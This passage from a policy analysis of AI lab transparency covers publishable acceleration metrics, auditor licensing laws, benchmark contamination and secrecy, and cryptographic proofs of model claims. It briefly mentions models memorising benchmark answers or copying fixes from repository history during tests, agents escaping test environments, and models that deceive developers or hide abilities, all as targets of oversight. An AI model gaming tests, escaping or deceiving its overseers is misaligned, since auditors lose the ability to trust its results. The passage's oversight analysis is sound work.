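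| Measure | What it would tell the public | What rivals would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of benchmark scores, including unreleased models | Whether capabilities are improving faster | Roughly how strong the lab's next models are | Covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, and depends on the choice of models and dates |
| Change in the growth rate of training compute | Whether more hardware could explain the acceleration | Little, if the lab gives no absolute amounts | Doesn't measure AI's contribution |
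| Code merged per employee | Whether output is rising | Very little | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Staff estimates of their productivity | Whether employees notice a change | Very little | People guess badly, and individual gains don't add up to faster progress |
| Share of research that AI leads | How much work needs close human direction | Which tasks agents can do, if the lab lists them | The lab defines "leads" |
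| Forecasts for future models | Whether more acceleration is coming | The lab's plans and expected lead | The forecasts may be wrong |
| Gains from particular methods | What is causing the acceleration | Which methods to copy | Publication would give away the secret |

The growth rate of benchmark scores seems the best measure to publish regularly. It relates directly to Anthropic's threshold, and METR has already published it without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. But rivals learn something about unreleased models from it, so a lab might wait a month or two before including the newest ones. A lab can publish the change in compute growth with even less risk. If training compute had quadrupled every year for three years, the lab could report an unchanged growth rate without revealing how many chips it used.

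A lab can safely publish how much code it merges, but the figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the same number to estimate how much more research each person could do. All his economic models showed more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him. If Anthropic also published how much of the new code it later deleted or rewrote, outsiders could test one of his main assumptions, and competitors would learn almost nothing useful.

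A lab should choose its measures and methods in advance. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a lab free to change its method each quarter could report almost any trend it liked. An evaluator with access to the records could confirm that the lab had used the same tests and counted every model.

Forecasts are the hardest case because they could give the earliest warning but also reveal the most about a lab's plans. Anthropic could let METR keep a dated copy of each forecast and publish it once the model it describes is on sale. The public would get the numbers too late to act on them, but could check whether Anthropic's earlier forecasts were accurate before deciding how much to trust its next statement about a threshold.

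## Licensed auditors and audits required by law

A public company's auditor checks a sample of its invoices and bank statements, keeps them confidential, and publishes a page or two on whether the accounts are fair. Investors see that opinion but rarely the documents behind it. An AI auditor could likewise read a lab's test records and publish only whether the lab had tested its latest model as its safety framework requires.

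METR did something close to this at Anthropic, but by invitation, and readers had no official standard for judging its work. Governments began to address this in 2026. Illinois passed the first US law requiring audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California decided to regulate AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would license them.

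### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines an auditor's job as checking whether a lab's claims about safety and security are true and judging the lab's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require extensive access to nonpublic information. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might carry out such audits, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

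They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. A model that passes every test can still be dangerous if the lab gives its agents too many passwords and doesn't monitor the agents.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly describe a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, requires more nonpublic information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

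Suppose a lab claims that none of its agents escaped from a test environment last quarter. A level 1 auditor might test the model and read the lab's incident summary. At level 2, the auditor might also search the logs and interview the engineers who run the monitoring. At level 4, the auditor would have to establish that the lab hadn't deleted or forged any logs, which is very hard to do on computers that the lab controls.

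The information an auditor sees depends on the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internals, the training process, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect the most sensitive material, a lab could show it to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could analyze or summarize data too sensitive for any auditor to read. That would protect secrets well, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, and a summary by the lab's own model would be of little use in an audit of whether that model deceives people.

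The lab's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. The lab could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions stopped being true, for example because the lab had released a new model.

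### The federal licensing bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make the federal government responsible for licensing auditors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on July 23. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

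The bill would require two kinds of audit. The first applies to a developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Unlike the state laws, this requirement would cover a lab that spends billions but sells fairly little.

The second applies to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years. They would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the lab's precautions are adequate. For example, if a lab promised to give each model a 50-question quiz about biological weapons, it would pass the compliance audit by giving the quiz, but an IVO would have to assess whether the quiz could detect a dangerous model.

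An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and describe their tests, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep up with the technology. The IVO could demand any unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems that it reasonably needed. Any security rules the lab imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on its access.

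The IVO would send its report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months, so the lab couldn't ask the IVO to soften a finding before officials saw it. METR's contracts, by contrast, have generally let labs see its reports before others do.

The lab would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term that could cover almost any description of a safeguard. Federal officials could read everything. They or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. This is close to the review procedure Hattingh proposed, but the bill lacks the public-interest exception he considered more important.

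The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction too broad. Presumably the lab would have failed to publish a proper report and could be fined up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a secret worth $100 million a month earns the lab about $3.3 million a day, so the lab could still profit by withholding it and paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to order publication, which would probably be more effective.

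The bill is less clear about whether officials receive unredacted compliance audit reports. One clause requires labs to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, while another gives officials only the redacted audit report.

Hiring an IVO would not protect a lab from lawsuits. The lab would gain a report that might reassure customers and insurers. It would also gain relief from state rules, because the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including audits and safety reports. Such preemption is politically contentious. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" when an earlier draft was circulating.

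### Illinois and California

The yearly audits in Illinois start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check the developer's compliance with the act and assess its internal controls.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it operates as intended. But a process can operate as intended and still be too weak. The auditor of the lab with the 50-question quiz could confirm that the lab gave the quiz, and perhaps that the lab described it honestly, but wouldn't have to find a better test.

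California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no lab has to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must first register. An evaluator who checked whether a lab followed the framework it published under SB 53 would probably have to register too.

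SB 813 started as a more ambitious bill. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the bill came from Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, and would originally have created a state commission on AI safety. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary of an early version, says certification might have protected developers from liability. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A lab could use a good audit to argue that it had been careful, but a jury could still disagree.

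The version of AB 1405 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to send the report to the audited company, but doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it and from disclosing confidential information in most circumstances. The final act only bars them from discussing a job with the company during the audit, and it leaves confidentiality largely to contracts and professional rules.

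| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lab hire an auditor? | Yes, above the revenue and spending thresholds | Yes, if it trains a frontier model and has revenue above $500 million | No | No |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the lab's framework and, at the largest labs, whether its precautions are adequate | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Depends on the audit | Controls needed to comply with state law |
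| Access | Whatever the auditor reasonably needs | Full access | No legal right | No legal right, but the report must list gaps |
| Confidentiality | Lab may set security rules, which must be narrow for an IVO | Lab may require on-site reading and forbid notes | IVO may redact its reports to the state | Left to contracts and professional rules |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report. Officials can read the full IVO report | Summary and redacted report, with a redacted copy for the state | IVO reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding, not on the labs | Report goes to the lab |
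| Independence | IVO must show independence from the AI industry, under rules still to come | No financial ties, no pay that depends on the result | No control by the lab, no pay that depends on the result | Auditors may not audit their own work or a recent employer |

The FRONTIER Act would probably override Illinois's audit requirement if Congress passed it, though companies and states might argue over whether an existing requirement is a "new" obligation. The California laws are more likely to survive because they regulate auditors and don't require labs to do anything.

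### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on September 29, includes a commitment to external auditors. AP reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord leaves open who counts as an auditor, what they can see, which standard they apply and who reads their report. A signatory could therefore claim to have an external auditor if it hired a team to investigate whether its models deceive their developers, or if it only paid an accounting firm to confirm that its board committee had met.

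### How financial audits earn trust

A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because readers know roughly what it means. Accounting rules determine when a company may count a sale as revenue, so two competent auditors who see the same contracts should reach similar answers. No comparable rule sets how many trials a lab must run before claiming that its model rarely deceives users.

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect and discipline audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI, with standards subject to government approval and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

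An accounting firm can lose a lawsuit over a misleading opinion, but IVOs would face much less risk. The FRONTIER Act would protect them from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed, unless the claimant proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO had caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct. An IVO that carelessly overlooked an obvious danger would therefore be protected from such claims.

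Some protection from liability is reasonable, because a catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in damage and few qualified people would join an audit firm that a single claim could bankrupt. But Congress could limit damages instead, for example to several times the audit fee, so that careless auditors would still have to pay. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with almost complete immunity.

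An IVO could still lose its license if a lab it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the lab then failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to record serious weaknesses, but also a reason to list every conceivable minor one.

A bad safety audit can go undetected for a long time, which weakens the threat. While a company that invents its profits eventually runs out of cash, a lab with poor safeguards may go years without a catastrophe simply because catastrophes are rare.

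### When the audited company pays

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing a lot of money if it argued with its client. The laws in Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose the next year's contract.

This problem could be worse in AI. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, whereas an IVO might have five. If each paid the same, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. Two labs could also tell each other which IVO was the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods when people move between labs and auditors, and standard contract terms to discourage labs from shopping for lenient auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to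 pay auditors.

Labs could pay into a common fund according to their revenue, and a public body would choose each lab's auditor and pay it a fixed rate from the fund for a term of several years. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to say falsely that a factory met the legal limit. These factories also reduced their pollution.

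The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may not have come from the payments alone. Rechecking a smoke measurement is also easier than rechecking a judgment about whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. Still, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and a second IVO could do that work.

Public funding would also remove auditors' dependence on labs, but it would make them depend on annual budgets and on officials who might want a particular answer. Donations have worked for METR, but they are less suitable for an audit that the law requires every year, because a lab can't comply if the auditor's donors lose interest.

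### Too few auditors and no agreed measure

The FRONTIER Act has two provisions meant to account for the shortage of qualified auditors. Its IVO requirement would take effect a year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client, and IVOs could subcontract specialized work. But licensing a single such IVO would begin that one-year period for every very large lab. If only one or two IVOs were available, the government might also hesitate to revoke a license, because the labs would then have nobody to hire. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, to report every year on the IVOs' number, capacity and independence.

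Illinois's 2028 deadline doesn't depend on the supply of auditors. California may increase the supply by treating licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting AB 1405's independence and competence rules. Accountants have long experience of checking records and internal controls, but few can tell whether a test would catch a model that hides its abilities.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told legislators that objective standards for AI audits didn't exist yet, and that a register without them would "breed distrust". A supporter of the bill replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements. That comparison supports the Chamber's argument as much as his, because financial audits rely on detailed accounting standards.

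The lack of standards is an even bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act's IVOs. Under the bill, a lab's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 0.5%, for an expected loss of $50 billion, and fails if it is 2%, for an expected loss of $200 billion. Nobody can currently measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so two honest IVOs could disagree. Many people would also object to a standard that accepts a 1-in-200 chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

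Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage in leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, because IVOs can then improve their methods as the technology changes. That is reasonable, since tests written into a statute today would soon be obsolete. But when labs choose their own IVO, competition may reward lenient methods as well as better ones. The government would have to examine the IVOs' methods closely enough to tell which are lenient, and would need much of the same scarce expertise to do it.

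Compliance audits are easier to do now. An auditor can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, had its monitoring switched on and reported every incident in its logs. These are mostly factual questions, and an auditor can publish the answers without revealing how the lab trains its models. A lab with a weak framework could still pass, so the public would also need to read the framework.

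## Keeping test material secret from the labs and the public

Test results mean little if the model has already seen the questions, even if an auditor can confirm that the lab ran the tests it promised. When a test is published, its questions and answers may end up in the next model's training data. A high score may then show only that the model remembers the answers, a problem known as contamination. Keeping a test secret can therefore make oversight more reliable, unlike most of the secrecy at labs.

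The effect of keeping test material secret depends on who keeps it secret and why. A lab that hides its internal tests from the public can still train its models on them. If an outside evaluator withholds a test, the lab can't see it either. Questions about making pathogens or nerve agents have to stay secret because the answers could help an attacker.

### How OpenAI found contamination

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before programmers fixed it. It has to write a fix that passes tests it isn't given. The original fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on them.

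OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three engineers checking each problem, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that an early clue to contamination came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 named the setting in its chain of thought and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Someone who saw only the finished code would have had much weaker evidence of contamination.

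OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and had 15 turns to get each model to reproduce what it had memorized. Other models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Gemini reproduced details of one problem's description and fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's ID number alone. All three models had been trained on at least some of the problems.

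This method can show that a model remembers a problem, but it can't rule out that the model was trained on it, since a model may have learned from a fix without being able to recite it. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

The tests were faulty too. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description didn't give. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, but one that works only from the description will usually fail, so faulty tests increase the scoring advantage a model gets from contamination.

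OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found much less contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because many of the tasks were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks broken, human engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

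That leaves about 512 sound tasks, but a model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of those tasks had tests that were too weak to reject incomplete work. On others, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it.

Models can also look up the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some had copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked access to those records and restricted the internet. The internet also has legitimate uses in programming, so the 14-point drop may overstate the effect of copying.

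### ARC-AGI's semi-private questions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Anyone can practice on the public tasks. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, also has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

To score a commercial model, ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to the developer's servers, after the developer agrees not to retain them. It accepts that some may leak anyway, so it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but the gap will also narrow if models approach a perfect score on both sets. By November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

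The foundation accepts donations from AI labs. Under its policy, donors get no access to the hidden tasks and can't delay results, which it publishes within 30 days of a model's release.

Even when a test's questions are secret, a lab can train its models on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there was no evidence that it had used the hidden tasks. On a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models. Keeping questions secret prevents models from memorizing them, but it can't show whether a model's skill extends beyond the kind of puzzle in the test.

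### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours, and sometimes days. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

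Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

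Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI disclosed in a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

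Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors and the public who funds a benchmark and who can see it. For 50 of the problems, it also planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. In Tier 4, a harder set it added later, it held back some of the questions too. It now publishes how much OpenAI can see, and it tested whether this access made a difference. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

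| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems Epoch AI held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on the problems in the left column. It did better in Tiers 1–3 and much worse in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, though, Epoch AI could easily miss a real ten-point advantage. OpenAI also had the questions for those 53 and could have hired mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results.

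Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. Few outsiders could have noticed the errors earlier. By contrast, an independent programmer was able to audit all of SWE-bench Pro and found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. Publishing a test doesn't ensure that its errors get fixed, though. The programmer wrote in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that he reported his findings to the project but got no reply.

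### Labs' internal tests

OpenAI uses internal and external benchmarks to make safety and release decisions, and it warns that flawed tests can distort those decisions. Its audits found serious faults in two public tests that many experts had used. Its internal tests may have similar faults, but the public can't inspect those tests to find out.

Labs have good commercial reasons not to publish tests they still use, but secrecy doesn't stop a lab from fitting its models to its own tests. This can happen by accident. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, that score will probably overstate the model's ability, even if no version was trained on the questions.

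An outside evaluator under contract could read a sample of the questions and check whether the people who train the models can open the test files. The lab could also keep a second set of questions that it uses only once, just before release.

### Tests with dangerous content

Evaluators can publish most tests once they stop using them, but they can't publish a test whose answer key would help someone make a biological weapon, because instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the test is retired.

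Publishing harmless substitutes is one alternative to secrecy. In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity after removing sensitive material. Anyone can check these questions for errors. But the questions test knowledge related to making a weapon rather than the ability to make one, and developers can train on them.

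If the real test has to stay secret, its developers can still publish the number of questions, how well human specialists did, and the model's overall score. They should be more careful with scores for each step of making a weapon, since an attacker could use these to learn where the model would help most. Specialists with permission to read the questions could confirm that they are accurate and relevant.

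A lab's safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company. To measure the model's underlying ability, Vals AI would have needed a version without the safeguards, like the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR had.

### What a score leaves out

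OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of more than 25% for o3, well above the roughly 10% that Epoch AI measured in April 2025. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for such differences: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on a different selection of problems. Readers couldn't tell from the scores alone which reason applied.

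Test settings alone can greatly change a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's test of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported 38.3% after changing two settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but OpenAI ran that test itself and may not have used the same tasks. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts that companies will use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

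The number of attempts also affects a score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but solved 8 different problems (17%) across the two. Grading errors can affect scores too. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a fault in its own grader had affected the scores on one problem, and it had to re-grade several models' answers.

Refusals can affect a score even more. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when a weaker Claude model answered the questions it had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first figure is useful to a customer whose refused questions will go to the weaker model automatically, and the second to one who will just get a refusal. Both customers need to know how refusals were counted before they can use a score.

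A lab or evaluator can disclose all of the following without revealing the questions:

- the version of the test, the number of questions, and a few examples or retired questions
- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the prompt, with a blank where the question goes
- the settings, and any limits on time or computing
- the tools the model could use, including internet access
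- the number of attempts at each question, and how the tester chose the final answer
- whether a program, a model or a person graded the answers, and any errors found since
- how many questions the tester excluded or the model refused, and how these counted
- who paid for the test, and who had seen the questions or answers

For its FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI publishes the full prompt, the token limits, the versions of the software tools, a log of corrections and 12 sample problems. None of this would help a lab train on the private problems.

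A lab that says the software around its model is a trade secret could publish two scores, one with that software and one with a simple public version. ARC Prize does something similar when it reports results from its own neutral setup separately from results that use a company's features.

### When neither side will hand anything over

An evaluator with a secret test doesn't want to send the questions to a lab's servers, but the lab is unwilling to provide a copy of the model because the weights are among its most valuable secrets. Usually the evaluator sends the questions and relies on the lab's promise not to keep them.

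In June 2026, Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it retain their prompts for 30 days, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. ARC Prize therefore refused to run its verified tests on the model. Anthropic had a reasonable safety argument, but its policy left outsiders with less evidence about a powerful new model.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. As of November, the default retention period is still 30 days, according to its *Covered Models*, but some business customers can opt out temporarily. Anthropic also plans to let customers keep the monitoring data on cloud systems they control. ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 on its first two tests, and for the newer Fable 5.2 on all three. ARC Prize presumably got an exemption, since its policy still requires one. OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts,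 according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. If OpenAI's method works well, labs will have less reason to insist on keeping test questions.

Evaluators can also limit the damage from a leak by releasing a test in stages. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 questions of similar difficulty and uses 100 a year. If next year's model scores 85% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, it was probably trained on the old ones. The evaluator can then retire the old questions and publish them so that others can check them for errors. But a score based on only 100 questions has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points either way.

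Alternatively, the lab can run the model and the evaluator can grade the answers. OpenAI and Epoch AI did this for 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. The evaluator can then keep the solutions secret without needing access to the model. But the lab sees the questions, and the evaluator has to trust that the lab ran the model as agreed and submitted every answer.

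Alternatively, both sides can use a trusted host, such as a government laboratory, which receives the model from the lab and the questions from the evaluator and releases only the results. ARC Prize acts as a host for some open-source entries. It checks that the code won't record the tasks or send them to unknown services, then swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the entry. This works because the entrants have already made their code public. A frontier lab would have to trust the host with weights that thieves would want to steal. This is why some researchers want to use secure enclaves, which can isolate the model and the test even from the host.

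## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A lab can sometimes prove a claim about a secret file without showing the file to anyone. It can do this with a cryptographic proof, or with hardware that runs an agreed program and hides the file from the machine's owner. Both approaches normally start with a cryptographic commitment, which binds the lab to the file's exact contents before anyone asks about them.

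### Commitments

The usual tool is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so a lab that publishes a file's hash can't replace the file later without someone noticing, a property cryptographers call binding.

A commitment should also be hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the contents. A plain hash isn't hiding if outsiders can guess the file's contents. Suppose a lab commits to a forecast that its research will speed up by some factor between 1.00 and 3.00. A rival could hash all 201 possible figures and see which one matches. The lab therefore appends a long random number to the forecast before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until it reveals the forecast.

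If Anthropic published such a hash for each forecast it showed METR, METR wouldn't have to keep dated copies. Once Anthropic revealed a forecast and its random number, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the forecast hadn't changed. But a lab could cheat by committing to five forecasts and later revealing only the one that came true, so it should publish a list of its commitments and reveal the forecast and random number behind each one.

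A lab may also want to commit to a long list, such as a year of test results, and later reveal only one item. It can hash each item, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single value is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that an item was on a list of about a million, the lab reveals the item and 20 hashes.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

To prove what a model does, a lab needs a zero-knowledge proof in addition to a commitment to the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the lab could prove that the model with a given commitment produced a particular answer to a particular prompt.

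The lab (the "prover") translates the model's calculation into a very long list of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate results. Showing everything to the checker (the "verifier") would reveal the weights, and checking it all would take at least as long as running the model. The prover therefore encodes the results as polynomials, arranged so that all the equations hold only if certain polynomials are identical. The verifier compares those polynomials at a random point.

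Checking one point is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks a point at random from *p* possible points, a false claim passes with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. For a degree of one million and 2^64 possible points, that is about one in 18 trillion.

The prover must commit to its polynomials before it learns which point the verifier will use, because otherwise it could construct false polynomials that agree there. In practice, the prover usually calculates the point by hashing its commitments, and it can't predict or control the result. The prover then doesn't need to exchange messages with the verifier, and anyone can check the proof later. The prover also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the few values the verifier sees reveal nothing about the weights.

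### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to test scores. The model provider keeps the weights and a large file called the proving key. The public gets the test questions, a hash of the weights and a small verification key.

The provider converts the model into equations and generates the two keys. It then runs the model normally on the test, makes a proof for each question and answer, and bundles the proofs. Anyone can check that every proof is valid and contains the same hash, and then calculate the score from the answers.

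A simple bundle reveals all the answers, which a competitor could use for distillation. The provider can avoid this with a further proof that combines the results and reveals only the score. The system still reveals the general architecture, such as whether the model is a transformer. That would be a problem for the lab in the earlier example, whose model no longer reasons in text.

Generating proofs took a lot of time and storage even for nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters (GPT-3 has 700,000 times as many). One proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and the proving key took up 219 gigabytes. Verifying the proof took less than three seconds. Since a language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, proving the results of a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken one machine about 32 days.

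South and colleagues therefore suggest a strategy of "predict, then prove". The provider answers immediately, stores a small record of each calculation and makes a proof only when a customer or auditor challenges an answer. If the challenges are random, the provider can't know in advance which answers it will have to prove.

### FlashProve and the current cost

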